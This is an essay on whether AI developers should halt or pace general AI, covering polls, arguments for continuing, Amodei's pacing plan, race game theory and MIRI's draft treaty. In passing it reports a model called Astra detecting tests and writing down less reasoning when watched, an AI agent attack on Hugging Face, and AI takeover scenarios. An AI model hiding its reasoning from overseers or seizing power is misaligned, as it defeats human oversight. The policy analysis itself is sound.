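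Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict. Drivers and power stations put strangers at risk every day, and neither could operate if each stranger had a veto. Society accepts these risks because a public authority sets the rules and most people share in the benefits. A similar standard for general AI would let a legislature decide, but with much more caution, because the possible harm is greater and nobody can opt out. By this standard the companies are acting wrongly now, but a vote could make building general AI legitimate. The argument from consent is therefore about who decides, and it supports refraining only while the public withholds its approval.

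Opinion polls suggest that most Americans oppose building superhuman AI now. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent thought that developers should not build it until it was proven safe, or should never build it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development, according to Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group. With a sample of that size, the margin of error on the 64 per cent figure is about two percentage points.

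The wording could matter far more. The 64 per cent includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would be happy to go ahead after a safety test, so it doesn't show how many support "never". "Proven safe" also sounds like something any sensible person would want, and respondents who chose it did not have to consider what harm waiting might do.

A later poll has a similar problem. For the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), pollsters showed 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements and asked them to choose. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that the voters preferred human control to speed of development by eight to one. Few people would choose speed over control in the abstract. The result might be closer if the alternative to control were an earlier treatment for cancer, or staying ahead of China.

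Some support remains when a question mentions a cost. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This is good evidence that most Americans would accept some delay, but such rules are much weaker than a ban. To test support for not building general AI, a pollster could describe the technology neutrally, name the likely costs of both building it and waiting, and offer "never", "not until it meets certain conditions" and "go ahead" as separate answers. The survey would also have to cover other countries, because Americans cannot consent for the other 96 per cent of humanity.

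## The case for continuing to build it

Those who want to keep building general AI, or at least oppose a halt, rely mainly on six arguments. The first five are that a halt could delay cures and economic growth, let less careful rivals take the lead, deprive safety researchers of models to study, end in a sudden jump in capability, or give governments dangerous powers. The sixth is that the risk is too small, or too manageable, to justify stopping.

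### Benefits that would come later

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei makes this argument partly from experience. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Cancer alone kills about ten million people a year, so if he is right, even a short delay would lead to many deaths. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discusses how many cancer cures might be lost in an eighteen-month pause.

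The best reply is that a halt to training would leave existing models running. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that businesses could keep finding uses for today's models, which could still transform science and medicine. A columnist in Semafor's *View* thinks current capabilities could drive years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. A halt would therefore delay only the benefits that need a better model than today's, and new drugs would still need years of human trials. This makes a pause of a year or two much less harmful than it first appears. The argument is weaker for a halt lasting decades, because by then better models might have made most of the important discoveries.

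### Less careful rivals

Amodei also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". President Trump put the argument more bluntly, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The same argument applies to companies. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (Associated Press, 2026), Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, describes colleagues who feel trapped because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

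Someone who accepts all of this can still want a halt that binds everyone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted by Shivam in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, agrees that nobody will stop unilaterally and concludes that developers must coordinate to slow down. A country that is ahead can also give up some of its lead to work on safety. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is more secure than Amodei suggests, particularly if the worry is that China would go on to push capabilities much further.

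The argument also omits the careful company's own effect on the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If rivals copy a leader's advances or raise more money to catch up, the leader helps bring about the careless competition it fears. The argument is therefore fairly strong against one company or country stopping permanently, but not against a pause shorter than its lead.

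### Capable models to study

Researchers may need powerful models to find out how powerful models go wrong. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter made little sense because models at the time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares slowing down to study them to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

Better models can also do some of the safety research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single problem and from the company that makes the models.

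This argument has weakened since 2023. Amodei himself calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and researchers could keep studying them during a halt. Some dangers may appear only in later models, but those models may also be harder to study, so the most informative models may be ones that already exist. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading.

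### A jump when the pause ends

If companies keep buying chips during a pause on training, their first run afterwards could be far larger than their last run before it. Suppose the compute they can use for training grows fivefold a year. After a two-year pause, the next run could be

5 × 5 = 25

times larger. Without the pause, a developer might have trained four models over those two years, each with about 2.2 times the compute of the one before, and tested each in turn. Sam Altman used a version of this argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that shorter timelines were more likely to lead to a slower takeoff because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning unused capacity for larger runs.

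The jump in model size after a two-year pause would not make powerful AI arrive any earlier, because the developer could then train a model about as large as it would have been training anyway. The developer would lack experience with the models in between, but safety researchers would have had two more years to work on the old ones.

The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. The last column of the table assumes that researchers keep improving their algorithms, tripling efficiency every year.

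| Yearly growth in usable compute | Jump after two years, from compute alone | Jump in effective compute if efficiency also triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 25 times | 225 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 81 times |
| 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 20 times |
| None | None | 9 times |

One reply is that a halt would cut investment in chips, which companies buy partly to train better models. If growth in usable compute fell to 1.5 times a year, the jump from compute alone would be only 2.3 times. But this reply and the one about forgone benefits weaken each other. If today's models could drive years of growth given enough data centres, companies would keep building data centres during the halt, and could later use many of the same chips for training.

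The other reply is that governments could lift the limit in steps. They might first allow a run 2.2 times as large as the last one, then a further 2.2-fold increase every six months if evaluators were satisfied, so the limit would rise fivefold a year. If usable compute were still growing fivefold a year, it would remain 25 times above the limit, and a company that broke the rule could make the whole jump at once. Raising the limit tenfold a year would halve the gap each year, but closing it would take more than four and a half years. Lifting the limit in steps is a good answer to the jump argument as long as governments can enforce the limit long after the pause ends.

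### The power to enforce a halt

A government that can halt AI development might abuse that power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint about Amodei's November essay from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam objected that the essay discusses at length how to control AI, but not how to restrain the officials who could shut it down. For example, a president could threaten to halt a company that had criticised him, or exempt military projects. The government's powers would also have to grow as better algorithms let smaller computers train dangerous models.

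Le Pogam adds that rules aimed only at leading laboratories would let those companies write the rules and shut out competitors. That is possible, but a rule that applies only to the largest training runs does not affect a start-up until it has nearly caught up with the leaders.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He still supports giving the government this power, because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

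Leaving AI companies alone carries a similar danger. The Institute for Progress warns that if a company automates its research, its internal models could become far more capable than anything the public has, giving the company great economic power and perhaps an advantage in hacking and persuasion. The argument from enforcement is therefore a good reason to limit a regulator's powers and let courts review its decisions. It is less convincing as a reason to have no regulator, unless governments are much more likely than companies to abuse such power.

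### A small or manageable risk

To take over the world, an AI system would have to try to do so and be able to defeat everyone else. Sceptics think this combination is very unlikely. Developers correct or discard models that behave badly. A system that did try to seize power would need to be very good at strategy, hacking, persuasion and much else to overcome the people and other AI systems working against it. Most such systems would fail, and each failure would prompt better defences.

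The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for this view. It led to pauses and stronger monitoring at OpenAI and, as the ChinaTalk panel discusses, affected people whom years of talk about extinction had not. But politicians have been slower to act. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged significant legislation unlikely before major incidents occurred. If the first major incident is a catastrophe, the lesson will come too late to prevent it.

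Misuse is also a problem for the sceptics, because a person with an engineered virus doesn't have to outwit humanity. Noah Smith, an economics blogger who writes that he loves AI, still sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people within a decade or two by designing such viruses. In his introduction to an article by Fist and Khan, he suggests it may hardly matter whether a person or a rogue system releases them.

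Amodei accepts that the risks are serious but believes that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Even if Amodei is right, the risks will be very small only if developers make the right choices, and he now says they need more time to do so. His claim therefore supports slowing down more than continuing at full speed.

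### Which arguments oppose any halt

| Argument | Does it apply to a halt that binds everyone? | Does it apply to a halt by one company or country? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone benefits | Yes | Less, because others would develop many of the same benefits |
| Less careful rivals | No | Yes |
| Models for safety research | Yes, though less than in 2023 | Partly, if researchers cannot study rivals' models |
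| Jump after a pause | Yes, if the halt is temporary and ends all at once | Less, because whoever paused would mostly be catching up |
| Danger of enforcement powers | Yes | Not if the halt is voluntary |
| Small or manageable risk | Yes | Yes |

The argument about rivals is the only one that applies just to a one-sided halt; the others also apply to a halt that everyone joins. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes that he would not. The answer matters because someone whose only objection to a halt is that China would keep building should be working hard for an agreement with China. But someone who expects a halt to prevent cures that would save millions of lives should oppose that agreement even if China would sign it.

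### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei had long thought that companies could manage the risks while moving quickly. Two developments in 2026 convinced him that they had to slow down. One was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

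Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His September plan called for evaluators inside companies and for coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. The companies might need antitrust waivers to coordinate. In November he also proposed legal requirements, including risk assessments, independent testing and a waiting period between generations of models.

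He gives three reasons for calling a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. These reasons explain "undesirable" better than "infeasible". The Indian Express reports that he thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He does not say what evidence would persuade the company, and Mowshowitz sees no reason to expect that Anthropic would realise its mistake in time. A commitment to stop would be much more credible if it named a test result that would trigger it.

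The timing is also a problem. Amodei wants to gain a year or two, but he puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. American companies could not slow down that much on their own without losing the lead, so his plan needs either Chinese cooperation or a longer lead. He hopes export controls will widen the lead over the next three to five years, which would leave more room to negotiate. But he also thinks AI capable of building its own successor may arrive soon.

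Lifland considers Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but much too weak. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His group estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay.

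Critics on the other side consider even pacing a mistake. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though possibly for other reasons.

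### Preparing to slow down without doing it yet

The Institute for Progress wants to build the ability now to slow AI research, and to decide later whether to use it. Its August 2026 report responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees. That letter does not ask for a slower pace yet either, as Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The institute proposes an "if-then" rule. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and these would serve as thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to other work, such as serving more customers with existing models, developing new applications or working on safety. Under this rule, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

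For now, the institute recommends 23 preparatory measures. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and a data centre built to show how outsiders could verify what its chips are doing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if the government implements it badly. They therefore favour measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger never appeared, and that would neither slow the spread of existing AI nor penalise cautious companies. They also fear that without preparation, a frightened public could demand cruder measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

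This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, and people who disagree about the danger can support many of the same preparations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also recommends building the ability to halt dangerous AI work, on the grounds that the likelihood of extinction on the present course is unacceptable.

The weakness of the if-then rule is that the government may notice too late that a company has crossed a threshold. In August the Institute for Progress noted that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing almost twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz points out that without Anthropic's unreleased models, the data could still be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. A government that watched only public models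 could easily have missed the acceleration. The institute's proposals for more openness from companies are the most urgent, because the rule depends on them.

### Those who reject any slowdown

The Trump administration opposes slowing American AI development. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that in September Trump complained of "negative forces" predicting things that he said would not happen. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he did not want to give up the American edge over China. The first argument is that the risk is small. The second is about competition with China, and it would be much weaker if China agreed to slow down too.

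Trump restated his position to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports of the speech disagree on an important word. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him as opposing any form of "globalist" regulation, whereas Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust". Only the "globalist" wording would leave room for strict American rules. In both, he called AI "almost completely good" and said people had to manage its "bad elements" very carefully.

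His administration is willing to slow AI development in China. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to get a licence before supplying advanced American chips to customers there. The rule fits a belief that the main danger is a Chinese lead, but it does little about the risk of an American company losing control of its own model.

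Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, takes a milder position. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while noting that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can decide when a model needs more work. That may be enough for faults that would embarrass a company or drive away customers, but a company in a close race has much less reason to wait when others would bear most of the harm.

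Some opponents would rely on the courts to correct this. The ChinaTalk panel discusses whether product liability could do so, in response to objections from David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI. Amodei wants to keep liability but does not think it is enough on its own, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

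## Whether a halt could be agreed and enforced

A halt that bound everyone would remove the worry about less careful rivals. To get one, the countries able to build general AI would have to agree to stop, check that the others had stopped, and keep outsiders from going ahead.

### Why a single exception matters

Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one does is

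1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

To bring this down to 10 per cent, each developer's chance would have to be about 1 per cent. Having fewer developers also helps, since the chance with only two is 19 per cent. This is one reason the narrow supply of AI chips matters so much.

In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises even when everyone means well. Suppose building the system would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each developer estimates that value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. A developer goes ahead if its estimate is above 0, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With ten developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 82 per cent, and any developer that does will have badly overestimated the value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this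 position defer to the group, for example by voting. If going ahead required at least six of the ten votes, the chance would fall to 0.2 per cent.

Real developers' errors are correlated because they read the same research and hire from the same companies. This makes it less likely that one developer goes ahead alone, but more likely that they are all wrong together, in which case voting would help much less. Once one developer does go ahead, the others have less reason to hold back, so a single exception could end a halt.

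### Two versions of the race

Whether a halt would last also depends on what each side wants. In the table, two countries each choose whether to race or stop. The numbers are invented ratings of how good each outcome is for one of the countries.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 6 | 6 |
| It races and its rival stops | 8 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
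| It stops and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whether its rival races or stops. Both countries therefore race and get a payoff of 2, although each would get 6 if both stopped. In the stag hunt, a country does better to stop if its rival stops and to race if its rival races, so the result depends on whether the countries trust each other to stop. If *p* is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is worth 6*p* and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so stopping is better when *p* is above 50 per cent.

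The games differ only in the value of winning the race alone, which depends on how dangerous a government thinks the technology is. Suppose winning safely is worth 10 and a catastrophe is worth −30. If *c* is the chance of catastrophe, winning alone is worth

10(1 − *c*) − 30*c* = 10 − 40*c*

A government that puts the chance of catastrophe, *c*, at 5 per cent values winning alone at 8. It is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it does better to race even if its rival stops. A government that puts *c* at 15 per cent values winning alone at 4. It is in a stag hunt, so it does better to stop if its rival stops too. A higher *c* should also lower the value of the outcomes where the rival races, because a rival's catastrophe would reach everyone, but this doesn't change a country's best choice when its rival stops. Better evidence of danger could therefore make an agreement possible even if the two governments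 trusted each other no more than before.

Some company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, notes that Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. These remarks are weak evidence of a stag hunt, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma also wants rivals to stop and could say the same thing. Trump has said that whoever wins with AI wins, which fits a prisoner's dilemma better.

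### What detection has to achieve

In a prisoner's dilemma, countries will keep an agreement only if cheating is likely to cost them more than it gains. Suppose cheating gains a country 4 if nobody notices and loses it 6 if others catch it. If *d* is the chance of detection, the expected gain is

4(1 − *d*) − 6*d* = 4 − 10*d*

so cheating stops paying once detection is more than 40 per cent likely. In a stag hunt neither country wants to cheat, but inspections are still useful because they show each that the other has stopped.

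The more a country could gain by cheating, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter it. If undetected cheating gained a country 54 instead of 4, that chance would have to exceed 90 per cent. Superintelligence might offer such a large gain, and a country that built it might also become too powerful to punish, so other countries would have to catch it before it finished.

Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how long a secret project takes. If intelligence agencies had a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering one, they would catch a year-long project 72 per cent of the time, which is easily enough to deter cheating in the first example. They would catch a four-month project only 34 per cent of the time, which is not enough.

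### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one of the most detailed plans for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It sets out a fifteen-article treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

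The agreement targets superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But it would halt progress before anyone built general AI that could automate AI research, so it would also prevent much of general AI.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer shares its code and data and uses only approved techniques; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree |
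| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, though people could keep running them. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Because each run needs two approvals, one pessimist can block it, which reverses the unilateralist's curse. If each country's inspectors wrongly refused 10 per cent of harmless runs, independently of each other, together they would block 19 per cent of them. That is reasonable if the alternative is a risk of extinction, but harder to justify if the danger is small.

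Governments would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Within 120 days, they would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Companies would keep ownership of their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members could not sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement without the coalition's authorisation, which would give those countries a reason to join.

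Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. They could watch a data centre's power use and network traffic, or rerun some of its declared work to see whether the results matched. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between them could prevent a data centre from training a large model while still letting it serve customers. If inspectors still could not be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Secure monitoring built into the chips may be two to five years away, so inspectors would need to be on site at first.

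Hidden chips are a harder problem. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think investigators could find a cluster, and how long that cluster would take to train a model under their assumptions about chip performance. The last column gives the training time for a model at the upper end of Aguirre's range for leading models.

| Cluster, in H100 equivalents | Ease of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
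|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Exempt from monitoring | 2 years | 200 years |

A small hidden cluster of 100 chips could break the rule quickly, but it would need years to match the largest training runs. Better algorithms would soon shorten that time. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after four years the same cluster would need less than five months to train a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

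The draft would therefore also restrict research on making general models much more capable or cheaper to train, on training across scattered computers, and on designing better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, the coalition would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a limit on computing last.

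Members would respond to violations with sanctions first. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the hardware, even in a country that had never joined. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large AI clusters or permanently disable them.

The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might last decades. Conditions for lifting it could include years of success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

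No government is ready to sign such an agreement, so the proposal also includes steps countries could take first. The United States and China might begin by making a joint declaration on responsible AI, promising not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and starting to track chips. They could then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs.

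### Where the agreement could fail

Scher and colleagues name several ways their plan could fail. A country outside the agreement might build superintelligence, or a member might do so in secret. Researchers might find a method that needs few chips, which would make most of the monitoring useless. Because the agreement lets chips keep running, a country could break it quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries perhaps a decade or more to respond, but it would mean giving up the benefits of existing AI.

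If evidence of a secret project emerged, leaders would have to choose between relying on the agreement to stop it and abandoning the agreement to race to build general AI themselves. The possibility of a secret project can therefore weaken the agreement even if no such project exists.

Another weakness has appeared since the draft agreement was written. The draft assumes that the AI systems of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. It warns that once models could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people ran existing models, which would be much more intrusive. That point may already have come. METR tentatively estimates that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from using AI. Under an agreement signed now, inspectors would have to distinguish models writing ordinary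 software from models improving their successors, perhaps in the same data centre.

The procedure for surprise inspections also has a gap, because either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would still watch each other, and a veto would look suspicious, but that would be a poor basis for bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. The threat of force is much more credible against a small country than against the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

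In June 2026, Anthropic compared a pause to nuclear arms control but said AI training would be far easier to hide than a missile silo, according to Channels TV. This is true of small training runs but less convincing for the largest, which need data centres too big to hide. Even so, a satellite can show that a data centre is operating but not what it is computing, so verification depends on letting inspectors in.

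### What earlier agreements show

Scher and colleagues cite many precedents but point out that these show only that governments can agree to such measures, not that the measures will work.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research was a success. In July 1974, a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, the Asilomar conference replaced the moratorium with safety rules that matched precautions to risk and still prohibited the most dangerous experiments.

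The Asilomar moratorium on recombinant DNA research was easier to agree on because it was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment. The field was small, public agencies paid for much of the work, and the biotechnology industry barely existed, so nobody had to forgo large profits. Researchers could also expect to resume once they had agreed on precautions. Pausing general AI would mean asking companies to forgo enormous revenue, and there is no comparable way to contain a superintelligence if they resumed. Asilomar is therefore better evidence for a brief pause on one kind of AI research than for a halt lasting decades.

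Nuclear test bans show how much an agreement depends on detecting violations. The 1963 treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly reliably. It left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. The superpowers kept to it partly because they could continue developing weapons through underground tests, though there were disputes over fallout that leaked from those tests. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

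In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990, after they had negotiated better verification. For years American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, probably in part because seismic waves travel differently through the rock at the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada. A compute cap could cause similar disputes, since inspectors would have to infer the size of a training run from indirect measurements. They would also have no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion, which can be detected thousands of kilometres away.

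The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, had no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn the programme's scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

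The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for AI. It was a large state project, yet it stayed mostly hidden for well over a decade, even after an accident that killed people. MIRI's draft addresses the most obvious failing by providing for inspections and protecting whistleblowers. Large data centres also use far more power than a biological laboratory, which should make them easier to detect. But the most important clue in the Soviet case came from a defector, and governments cannot rely on one coming forward.

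An agreement on superintelligence might also have to meet a higher standard than any of these. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Most people would call that a partial success, but if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an agreement would have to stop anyone from building one.

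### Where the politics stands in December 2026

The strongest proposal in the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years.

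Within three weeks, the sponsors changed their description of what the bill would ban. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition covers general AI, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers some models already on sale. The announcement of the bill's introduction, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that "exceeds" people across most domains. Under that wording, a system that only equalled people could escape the permanent ban, though the pause would probably apply to it.

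Both definitions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity, an ability that nobody could safely test for directly. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by presuming that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Adding a similar presumption to the Sanders bill would make it easier to enforce, but Congress would be less likely to pass it.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, even though some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. A milder bill with support from both parties, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency publish guidelines for using AI agents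 safely, but Common Dreams notes that these would be voluntary.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary too. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, so a company could comply fully and still build general AI as fast as before.

At a summit the same month, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China calls them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not specifically about systems that surpass people.

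Before Trump's November visit to Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each country warn the other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to always involve people in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

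These steps resemble the early stages of MIRI's plan. The incident channel could be especially useful, because an AI agent that breaks into another country's computers could look like a deliberate attack. But neither government has agreed to declare its data centres, give notice of large training runs or admit inspectors. Without some of these measures, neither could tell whether the other had stopped.

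At the United Nations in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, adds that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. None of these requests amounts to a halt, and either the United States or China could veto a binding Security Council decision to impose one.

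Aguirre wants countries without leading AI companies to apply pressure too, by barring from their markets any company that does not meet basic safety requirements. A large group of countries could do this without waiting for the United States or China. Companies that need foreign customers would have to take the ban seriously, but it would not put pressure on a military project with no customers.

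## Estimating what an intervention would prevent

The costs of a treaty, a market ban or a six-week delay are fairly easy to describe, since they include lost revenue and later cures. The benefit is that a catastrophe becomes less likely, and few people who argue about these measures estimate by how much. The effect of a measure is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(catastrophe without the measure) − P(catastrophe with the measure)

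If a treaty lowered the risk from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, its effect would be 4 percentage points.

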